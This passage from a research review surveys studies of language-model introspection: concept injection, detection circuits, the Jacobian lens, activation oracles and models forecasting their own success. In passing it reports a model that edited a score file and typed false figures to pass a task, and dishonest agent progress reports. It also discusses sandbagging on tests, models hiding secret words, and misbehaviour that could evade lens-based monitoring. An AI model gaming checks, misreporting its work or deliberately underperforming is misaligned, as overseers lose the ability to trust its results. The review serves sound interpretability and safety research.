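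Even the basic result is uncertain in some models. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, another online post, reports that a search across layers and injection strengths found no reply that met Lindsey's criteria. When the injection was strong enough for Llama to name the concept, the rest of its text was nonsense. Some of the disagreement could arise because Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent replies out of their percentages and kept settings where as few as 5% of replies might be coherent. They also say their AI grader is sometimes "overly permissive".

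### The second-order condition

Singh and colleagues accept that some models detect injections, but ask what the detection consists of. Every output of a language model depends on its activations. A model that classifies a film review as negative uses an internal representation of sentiment, but nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues therefore require introspection to involve *second-order computation*, in which the report comes from a representation about another representation. The first representation might encode "my normal representation was manipulated" or "my answer was produced by guessing".

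They explain the difference with computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a *reflective* program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large could catch most injections. It would depend directly on the internal state, but it would not represent that state as a state of its own. Its reports might be identical to those of a real self-monitor, so accuracy alone can't show which of the two a model has.

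Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of stronger evidence. The internal signal should respond to the whole range of cases it is supposed to represent. Other parts of the model should use it as information about the model's own processing, for example to hedge an answer. Researchers should be able to separate the signal from its usual cue, for example by making activations large without an injection.

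Their own experiment tests a weaker requirement, that a model can tell an injection from anything else unusual. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a *gaslight* condition, in which they left the activations alone but opened the prompt with about twenty lines such as "You are obsessed with olives" and "Nothing matters except olives".

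When the only choices were an injection or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B behaved much as Claude had, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also reported injections on gaslight trials. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on 10.9% of trials with a real injection and 48.5% of gaslight trials.

The researchers then gave the models a third option, a manipulated prompt. These are Llama-3.1-70B's answers in one version of that test:

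| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama was better at detecting an injection than at identifying it. It labeled real injections as manipulated prompts more often than it gave actual manipulated prompts that label. Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the two-way test may reflect *anomaly detection*, a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

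The result counts less against claims about introspection than it may seem to, because the manipulation was visible in the prompt, and a model that misses it is partly failing at reading. Singh and colleagues also concede that a system that really monitors itself might not know where a state came from. Similarly, a person can know that a tune is stuck in her head without knowing whether she heard it on the radio.

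The injections also differed from Lindsey's. Singh and colleagues used whichever layer gave the most accurate detection, which for Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2 of 80. Activations that early are still close to the words of the prompt, so an injection there may be harder to distinguish from a change in the text than an injection two-thirds of the way through the model. They could not test the Claude models because those models' activations are not available outside Anthropic.

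### Labels that the text gives away

Other researchers have tried to test introspection without altering the model's internal states. Singh and colleagues re-examined a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues that used short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". For each sentence, Ji-An's team computed a number from the model's activations and used it to assign one of two labels. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Because the labels came from the model's activations, success seemed to require access to those activations.

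Singh and colleagues checked whether the text alone was enough by training simple classifiers on the word vectors that enter the network's first layer, before any processing in context. With the same number of labelled examples, the classifiers matched or beat the models.

Some of the labels came from a direction in the activations that separates ethical from unethical conduct, so a model could get them right just by judging whether the conduct was ethical. Singh and colleagues replaced this direction with an arbitrary one, which they obtained by shuffling the ethical labels first. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

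They found the same problem in a 2026 experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicts something the model knows, such as by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict how strongly its activations favoured each answer, choosing from three levels. On a balanced test, where guessing scores 33%, Llama-3-70B scored 47% for the true answer and 39% for the false one. A classifier given only the names "France" and "Rome" scored 49% and 51%.

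These classifiers show that the tasks do not require introspection, but not that the models solved them without it. The drop on arbitrary labels is also ambiguous, because a model might have access to its activations and still fail to learn a meaningless pattern from a few hundred examples. Concept injection avoids the original problem because the text is identical with and without the injection.

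### A circuit that switches off "no"

The best evidence that detection involves more than a bias comes from inside a model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, whose authors include Lindsey, traces the process in Gemma3-27B with 500 concepts. The researchers found two groups of features:

- **Evidence carriers** lie mostly in the layers just after the injection and become more active as it gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each responds weakly to changes in a particular direction. Some fit the concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to things like interjections.
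- **Gates** lie in later layers and promote the answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and the evidence carriers suppress them.

The model's default output, then, is a denial that anything has happened, and an injection turns this denial off if it activates enough evidence carriers. Resetting the most important gates to their levels without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' levels from an injected trial into a normal one produced false reports of an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

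Resetting the gates had less effect on naming. The researchers started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let it fill in the concept. Resetting the gates lowered its accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and naming are largely separate. But the concept still affects whether the model notices. Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time and never detected "monuments".

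The circuit is also hard to explain as a simple push towards "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and injected the difference between the two in each direction. If a vector worked by pointing towards "yes", its opposite would point towards "no", but in 23.3% of pairs both injections triggered a detection. A single direction accounted for about 31% of the variation in how detectable the concepts were, so a simpler effect may still contribute.

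Nobody had trained Gemma to detect injections, and its base model could not do it. The base model reported an injection on 42.3% of normal trials and about as often on injected ones. To find out when the ability appears, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. The ability first appeared after *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. Training only on the better replies did not produce it. The researchers did not work out why comparing replies has this effect.

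Posttraining also seems to hide some of the ability, perhaps because it teaches assistants to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to the activations on every trial raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without causing any false alarms.

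Singh and colleagues cite this work as a first step towards the evidence they want. It does not settle their question, because gates that respond to many kinds of disturbance could be part of either a self-monitor or an anomaly detector connected to the word "No".

### From 0.3% to 39.9%

A model's answer can also depend heavily on what it has just read. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a fairly small open model, only while it processed the first part of a conversation, whose wording they had fixed. They removed the concept before asking the model about it, so the model could not be reacting to an ongoing injection or to odd words of its own. It had to use traces in the stored results of its earlier processing, which language models keep to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

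With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document explaining how information about earlier internal states could reach later ones, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only 0.8% without one.

The model may not have learned anything from the document. The best of the 24 prompts contained a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and meaningless filler text as long as the document. Accuracy with this prompt was 84%, where guessing would give 50%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document instead reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen also did about as well when it was wrongly told that researchers had fine-tuned its weights, so it apparently could not identify what kind of change they had made.

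Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether injection biases the model towards answering "yes". Injection hardly affected answers to factual questions with clear answers, but it shifted answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Answers to the question about injection shifted by up to 39.1 points, but under some prompts they shifted less than answers to the confusing questions.

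The researchers used the *logit lens* to see what happened before the answer. This method converts the activations at a middle layer into the word probabilities the model would give if processing stopped there. On injected trials, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. The model would have seemed unable to detect injections at all if tested only on its answers to the plain prompt.

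The late layers also held information about which concept had been injected. When the model had to choose the concept from a numbered list of nine, the researchers could read the right choice from these layers 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that traces of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues agree.

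### Finding the altered sentence

Asking a model where a change occurred avoids its bias towards answering "yes". *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), by Ely Hahami and colleagues, introduced a test in which a model reads several numbered sentences and identifies the one for which researchers altered its internal state. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used nine sentences, so guessing would score 11%. At the best setting, the base model of OLMo 3 32B chose the right sentence 89.6% of the time. Half of the trials used random vectors instead of concept vectors.

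Models can locate noise too. Rubin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fornasiere and colleagues, who altered sentences by adding random numbers to a model's activations or by *dropout*, which randomly sets some activations to zero. OLMo models learned to locate both kinds of change during pretraining. Noise represents no concept, so the models cannot have succeeded just because the change made them more likely to mention one. This ability also appears earlier in training than yes-or-no detection did in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which suggests that the two tasks require different abilities.

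However, locating a change may not take much self-knowledge. Rubin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in pretraining, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still no better than guesses. It scored 37.2% even when the network was untrained and its weights were random. The network's structure alone carries a trace of the change forward, and the model only has to learn to use it.

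These injections were also large, at four times the typical size of the activations, and the researchers made them at the first layer. Injections of the same relative size at layer 6 reduced the model's score from 89.6% to 37.7%.

### What this implies about ordinary self-reports

If a model can detect an injection, at least some of its statements about itself depend on its internal states and are not just imitations of how people talk. Other experiments have trouble showing this because of *causal bypassing*, in which an intervention produces an accurate report that does not depend on the state it describes. This may happen when fine-tuning changes a model's self-description along with its behaviour. The vector for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of tampering, so Morris and Plunkett, who described causal bypassing in 2025, consider detection the strongest existing test for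 ruling it out.

The finding also matters for safety testing, where some researchers add vectors to a model's activations to make it less likely to recognise a test. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues warn against assuming that a model cannot detect these changes.

A model that correctly detects an injected concept may still be wrong about the other details it reports. Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense", and in other trials it claimed to have an emotional reaction. Lindsey could verify only that it had detected an injection and named the concept, and he thinks the other details may be embellishments. A model that succeeds at one task also may not succeed at another, since detecting an injected concept and recognising a planted reply depended most on different layers.

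Training can make detection much more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a study by Rivera and Africa in which a fine-tuned model detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of new concepts, without false alarms. But the training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and nobody has shown that it makes a model's other self-reports more accurate. Even when a model reports an internal signal accurately, it may be relying on something that merely accompanies the signal, as Tang and colleagues found in work that Rubin and colleagues cite.

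Most of the states that people ask about also differ from an injected vector, which stands out because it does not fit the context. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by its own method, or an assistant gives way to a mistaken user, the model's activations are normal for that situation, so a model that could detect only anomalies would not detect either state.

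## Which internal states a model can put into words

When users ask a model how it reached an answer, they are asking about its ordinary processing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how much of that processing a model can report. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found a small set of representations that the model can name, control and reason with. Most of its processing takes place outside that set.

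### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works less well in earlier layers, which represent words differently from the last layer. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, corrects for the difference. Suppose a researcher nudges the activations at one layer. The nudge will slightly change the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. For a single prompt, a grid of numbers called a Jacobian matrix describes the size and direction of these changes. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the matrices over a thousand prompts:

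$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\; s \le t}{\text{mean}}\; \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h_{\ell,s}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,s}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $s$, and $z_t$ is the last layer's residual stream at the same or a later position $t$. The fraction is the Jacobian, and the mean is over all prompts $p$ and pairs of positions. This gives one matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer.

To read an activation $h_\ell$, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last step:

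$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The function $\text{norm}$ rescales the vector. $W_U$ is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and $\text{softmax}$ turns the scores into probabilities. Ranking the tokens by probability shows which words the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

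The averaging separates a word the model could say from how it is using the idea at that moment. When Sonnet reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its representation of a spider pushes it towards "8", but across many other contexts the same representation would more often lead it to say "spider". The lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

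The lens assigns every token its own vector at each layer. There are more of these vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so enough of them could add up to almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the activations one can build by adding only a few of the vectors, usually 25 at most, without subtracting any. Any activation then splits into its nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and it held meaningful content only from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end.

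### Naming, holding and using a concept

In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Sonnet answered, the lens listed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer vector with an equal amount of the rugby vector, Sonnet answered "Rugby". They had expected some such effect because they had built the lens from the effects of activations on words.

The researchers also ran a harder test, which checked whether the rest of a concept's representation would work just as well. They made concept vectors the way Lindsey had for his injections, split each one into its J-space part and the remainder, and scaled the two to the same size. They then used each part to replace the model's choice. They made a similar comparison with two-step questions like the one about the spider, where replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

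| | Naming a chosen item | Answering a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the representation's variance in the J-space | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Exchanges that worked, using the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Exchanges that worked, using the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The same, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

An exchange counted as successful in the naming test if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and in the two-step test only if the new answer was the most likely one. The last row matters because later layers can use the remainder to write the concept back into the J-space. Blocking this removed most of the remainder's effect. A small part of each representation therefore had nearly all the influence on these answers.

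The model seems to have used the animal to work out the number. When the researchers compared the layers at which different exchanges worked, exchanging the animal took effect about 17% earlier than exchanging the number. This makes it less likely that the spider vector also contained a trace of "8" and that exchanging it changed the answer directly.

Models can also put a concept into the J-space on request. When Sonnet was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly while the lens listed "orange". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in its J-space, followed by "seven" at later layers. As in Lindsey's aquarium experiment, telling a model to ignore a concept still made the concept somewhat active. In some tests, merely mentioning a concept increased its activation almost as much as telling the model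 to focus on it.

When the researchers told Sonnet not to think about something, words beginning with "fail" appeared near the top of the list in 93% of trials, compared with 17% for its base model. "Damn" appeared there in 82%, compared with 30%. Sonnet may have detected its own lapse, but Gurnee and colleagues have not shown that the lapse caused these words. The instruction alone might have caused them.

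### What a sincere report can miss

A model has to keep track of line length to continue a text with lines of fixed width. Sonnet broke its lines at about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there, and in one example Sonnet answered "46". Replacing the counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not move the line break. Sonnet used the length in both tasks, but the length entered the J-space only when Sonnet was asked for it.

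A concept can also be in the J-space without affecting the task. While Sonnet read a Spanish passage, the lens listed "Spanish" whatever task Sonnet was given. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", Sonnet named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap.

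A sincere report can therefore describe the J-space accurately but omit the processing that produced the behaviour. If a user asked Sonnet how it chose where to break a line, it might correctly give the number of characters, but it would be using a different representation from the one that placed the break. Arithmetic may be similar. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order, so the model could probably have reported those steps. It may be unable to report how it added 4 and 17, which would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method for 36 + 59. Gurnee and colleagues did not test such explanations, so this is an inference from their results.

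To see what a model can do without the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet could still write fluently, judge the sentiment of a text, answer MMLU questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. On two-step questions, the strongest version of this removal reduced its accuracy almost to zero. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its maths performance fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

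Removing the most active J-space content also changed how models described experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet normally used words for sensations and feelings, but after the removal it wrote in a detached, mechanical style. Its style changed in the same way when it described a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, so the change does not show that the original narration described anything the model had experienced.

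A model may also fail to mention something it could report. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the file containing the score instead. The lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures. In another experiment, the researchers began Sonnet's reply with an option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in its J-space, yet in 88% of cases Sonnet argued for that option.

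### Limits of the lens

The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate entries, and the list does not show how the words are related. Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret some of the lists.

The lens probably misses some reportable content too. In one test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in simple factual questions, and the answer changed as expected in only 76 of 192 trials. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the J-space, especially numbers. The model may have handled these outside the J-space, or represented them in a reportable form that single-word vectors do not match.

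Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will depend on the J-space, and they do not know what causes a representation to enter it. They consider the lens useful for monitoring models but not sufficient, because a model might practise a kind of misbehaviour so often in training that it becomes automatic and no longer passes through the J-space.

### A comparison with human consciousness

The term "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work separately and unconsciously, and a person becomes conscious of information when a shared workspace broadcasts it to those systems. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the research (*A global workspace in language models*, 2026). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and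 Naccache, discuss how closely the J-space resembles the human workspace that their own theory describes.

Dehaene and Naccache argue that a conscious machine would need to make information available for many different uses and to monitor itself, which includes detecting its errors and modelling what it does and doesn't know. They think the J-space meets the first condition but see only preliminary signs of the second. Self-monitoring matters more for self-knowledge, since a model could report that it was representing "spider" without being able to tell whether "spider" was the right answer. Dehaene and Naccache suggest testing whether the J-space represents the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge.

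They also asked whether information enters Claude's workspace abruptly, as it does in people. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two countries. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the network, the activations settled on one country or the other.

Dehaene and Naccache also doubted that the J-space held 25 separate ideas, when people can hold three or four. The researchers had Sonnet read lists of unrelated words and found only about six of them in the J-space at a time. The J-space could hold far more words from a single category, including some that Sonnet had not read yet, which suggests that the J-space was representing the category.

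These results make the J-space look more like the human workspace, but Dehaene and Naccache emphasise that Claude has no body, no lasting memory of events and no brain-like activity that continues without input. They believe that being conscious of information is nothing more than having it in such a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

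### Training models to explain themselves

Training might extend what a model can report about itself. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li proposes training models to explain their own workings in answer to ordinary questions. If a medical model diagnoses acid reflux because the user suggested it, its explanation should include that suggestion. Li sets three conditions for these explanations. They must match the model's behaviour or mechanisms. A change in the explanation must produce a change in the behaviour or mechanisms, and vice versa. They must also be better than the explanations another model could give with the same resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

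Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that changing what a model would say can change what it does. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks and trained it to reflect on principles such as honesty. They then tested it without interruptions, by asking it for progress reports on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. The average dishonesty score of its reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22.

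Li's third condition is more controversial. She expects models to have an advantage in explaining themselves because another model must first learn to translate their activations. Singh and colleagues agree that this puts other models at a disadvantage, but they attribute it to the models' architecture and don't consider it evidence of introspection. Their view fits the finding that Llama-3.1-8B's predecessor could explain the newer model's features about as well as the newer model itself could.

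Li also expects practical difficulties. One is that training a model to describe its behaviour can change the behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar found. Another is that many explanations are easy to guess. In "Paris is the capital of", "Paris" obviously matters more to the next word than "the" does, so a model can give the right answer without examining itself.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* describes a form of training that avoids the second problem. The researchers injected a concept vector into one of ten sentences and trained a model to pick out which one. In the tests, the text was the same wherever they injected the vector, so the words could not give away the answer. A one-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%, while its MMLU score fell only from 49.1% to 46.7%. Training with random vectors instead of concept vectors raised accuracy on the sentence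 task only to 14.9%.

The trained model must have used its internal state, but it may not have learned a broader skill. The researchers also tested whether it could tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. They cite an improvement from 30.2% to 52.2% as evidence that the skill transferred, but guessing would score 50%. At the best combination of layer and strengths, the model reached 100%, up from 49.9%, so the training may have helped in some settings. The sentence task may require little more than learning to use a signal that Rubin and colleagues found even in untrained networks.

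### Reading activations or guessing from text

*Activation oracles* answer a much wider range of questions. To make one, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025, *Activation Oracles*) trained a copy of a model to take activations as part of its input. A prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" At each of the first three question marks, the researchers scale one of the original model's activation vectors to the size of the copy's own activation, then add the two together. They trained the copy on about a million examples in which it had to describe a system prompt, classify a text or predict the words before or after the activations.

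An oracle examines activations from a separate run of the model, so its answers are not strictly self-reports, though they do indicate what a model could learn to put into words. But an oracle may also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Researchers call this *text inversion*.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by asking the oracle about information that was not in the text. They used versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had been trained only on the original Gemma, so it could not have learned in training which words were secret. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

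In another test, they trained models on biographies of invented people and gave the oracle only the activations for "My name is" and a name. When asked about details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for openly available models answered correctly about 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 35%. Text inversion cannot explain the correct answers, but most answers were wrong, and the oracles had not learned to express uncertainty.

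Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) devised a stricter check in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They gave Qwen3-32B pairs of problems, one complete and one missing information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They then found phrases that occurred in its reasoning about both, such as "That means we only need to". The model's internal states should have differed between the two versions even though the words were the same. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing information.

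An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. When Jakkli and colleagues asked a Qwen oracle what Qwen was hiding about the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square, its answers sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later version of the work, recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check. The oracle did better at detecting an artificial change. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" vector to the model, the oracle detected it before a reader could see any difference in the text.

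Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think some of the poor results came from the scoring. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On one sycophancy test, an oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But when the researchers compared how strongly it leaned towards "Yes", it leaned further for a sycophantic case than for a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. The scoring cannot explain all the failures, because Jakkli and colleagues had already used this method on their own sycophancy test and got 60%.

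Bauer and colleagues also improved the training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received activations from the first part only, so text inversion was less useful. The new oracles gave more specific answers but still often invented details. Asking the same question several times helped identify reliable answers. In the secret-word test, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time overall, but 94.3% of the time when at least eight of its ten answers agreed. That level of agreement occurred in only 19.4% of cases.

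A model trained to explain its own activations might also have trouble identifying faults it had before that training. In the secret-word and biography tests, the oracle was trained from a model without the secret or the new facts, and it examined an altered version of that model. *Activation oracles significantly underperform*, an online post, describes oracles trained from models that already had an unusual habit. Those oracles rarely identified the habit.

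## Predicting success: calibration and discrimination

A model that cannot explain how it works might still predict whether it will succeed at a task. Researchers can easily check such predictions by asking the model for its probability of success, letting it attempt the task and grading the result.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

Suppose a model forecasts its success on ten coding tasks. It gives itself a 0.9 chance on six of them and succeeds at four. It gives itself a 0.6 chance on the other four and succeeds at one.

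*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities match its actual success rates. The simplest measure is *overconfidence*, the mean forecast minus the success rate. The mean forecast here is 0.78 and the model succeeded on half the tasks, so it is overconfident by 28 percentage points.

*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. Researchers measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher forecast, with each tie counting as half. For example, five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. If the success has the higher forecast in 12 pairs, the lower one in 2, and the two are tied in 11, the AUROC is (12 + 5.5) / 25 = 0.70. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect forecaster would score 1.

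The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

| Forecast | Outcome | Tasks | Squared error per task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Success | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | Failure | 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 0.6 | Success | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
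| 0.6 | Failure | 3 | 0.36 | 1.08 |

The total is 2.90, so the Brier score is 0.29. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. The forecasts are worse than that as probabilities, even though their order contains useful information.

A developer with a record of these results could recover that information by replacing each 0.9 with 0.67 and each 0.6 with 0.25, the actual success rates. This removes the overconfidence and lowers the Brier score to 0.21. The AUROC stays at 0.70, because relabelling cannot separate tasks to which the model gave the same number. The developer can therefore correct poor calibration this way, at least while new tasks resemble the old ones, but not poor discrimination.

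The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a task has a true chance $p$ of success and the model says $q$, its expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the model's stated probability equals the true chance of success. The first term depends on the task and is largest when that chance is 50%, so one model can have a better Brier score than another just because its tasks were less uncertain.

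### Before, during and after

When a forecast is made matters as much as how accurate it is. Before the work starts, a forecast helps someone decide whether to assign the task. During the work, it can help them decide whether to stop early, and afterwards, whether to accept the result. The model also has different evidence at different times. Beforehand, it has the task description and any information it has about its own abilities. Afterwards, it can check its work for mistakes, as any reviewer could.

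Much of the early research used short questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models for the probability that their own answer was true. Accuracy rose when they kept only the questions where that probability was above 0.5. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. Predicting success is harder for an agent, because the prediction has to cover a long series of actions rather than one fact.

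### Contracts worth a dollar

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models from 2024 and 2025. In the first, each model read 1,140 Python tasks and estimated the probability that it would solve each one in a single attempt. It attempted the tasks in separate conversations. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before giving its forecast.

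Every model was overconfident, though the prompt included a warning that failing a task after predicting success would be a very costly mistake. Most discriminated better than chance. More capable models were generally no better at forecasting, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose. AUROC also seemed to improve from one Claude model to the next, but most Claude models still scored below several of the Llama and GPT models.

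The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. A model received nine contracts in turn, each for one coding task. For each contract, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, earning a dollar for a correct solution or losing a dollar for a wrong one. Its earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in its context window. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 sequences, one for every possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of all the tasks were solvable.

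If a model accepts a share $a_s$ of the soluble contracts and a share $a_f$ of the insoluble ones, its average profit per offer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a_s - a_f)$$

A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would earn nothing overall. One that accepted 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones would earn 20 cents per offer, and one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents.

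The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned the most from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it was no better at telling the tasks it would complete from those it would fail. Accepting fewer contracts still helped because its forecasts already contained some information that it had not been using. GPT-4.1 kept accepting about as many contracts and earned roughly nothing. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

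No model's stated confidence fell far enough. After failing half the tasks they had seen, all of them still gave average forecasts above 50%. Acceptance rates fell much more than forecasts did because the models were risk averse. A contractor maximizing average profit would accept any task with a better than even chance of success, but these models required a higher probability, so a small drop in confidence could take many contracts below the cutoff.

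Barkan and colleagues found that each model's decisions closely followed such a cutoff, so they describe the models as approximately rational decision-makers with bad estimates. They take this as some evidence that the models act on the probabilities they state. However, each model wrote its probability just before its decision, in the same reply, and could have based the decision on that number. The prompt also told models that accepting a contract and failing meant they had been overconfident and should be more judicious. The Sonnet models may have been better at following this advice than at learning from failure without it.

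In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They could make up to 70 tool calls on each problem, and after every call they estimated their chance of success. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with a problem.

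The Sonnet models' discrimination first improved and then fell below its starting level. They quickly became confident on the tasks they went on to solve, which raised their AUROC. But their confidence also gradually rose on the tasks they went on to fail, until it differed less between the two groups than at the start. Several Sonnet models discriminated much better when asked to reflect on the finished work. Most OpenAI models improved modestly as they worked. Models that reasoned step by step did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

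Overconfidence could make it harder for a model to hide its ability by deliberately aiming for a particular low score on a test. To hit that score, the model would have to predict which questions it could answer. If it overestimated how many it would get right, it would deliberately answer too many wrong and score lower than intended. Barkan and colleagues think evaluators could probably detect this in the models they tested, but warn that calibration could improve quickly.

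### A 22% success rate and a 77% forecast

Harder tasks produced larger errors. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change an average of 107 lines in about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35%, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

A separate agent running on the same model made each forecast. Before the attempt, it could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it reviewed the proposed patch. In a variant of the review, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving a probability.

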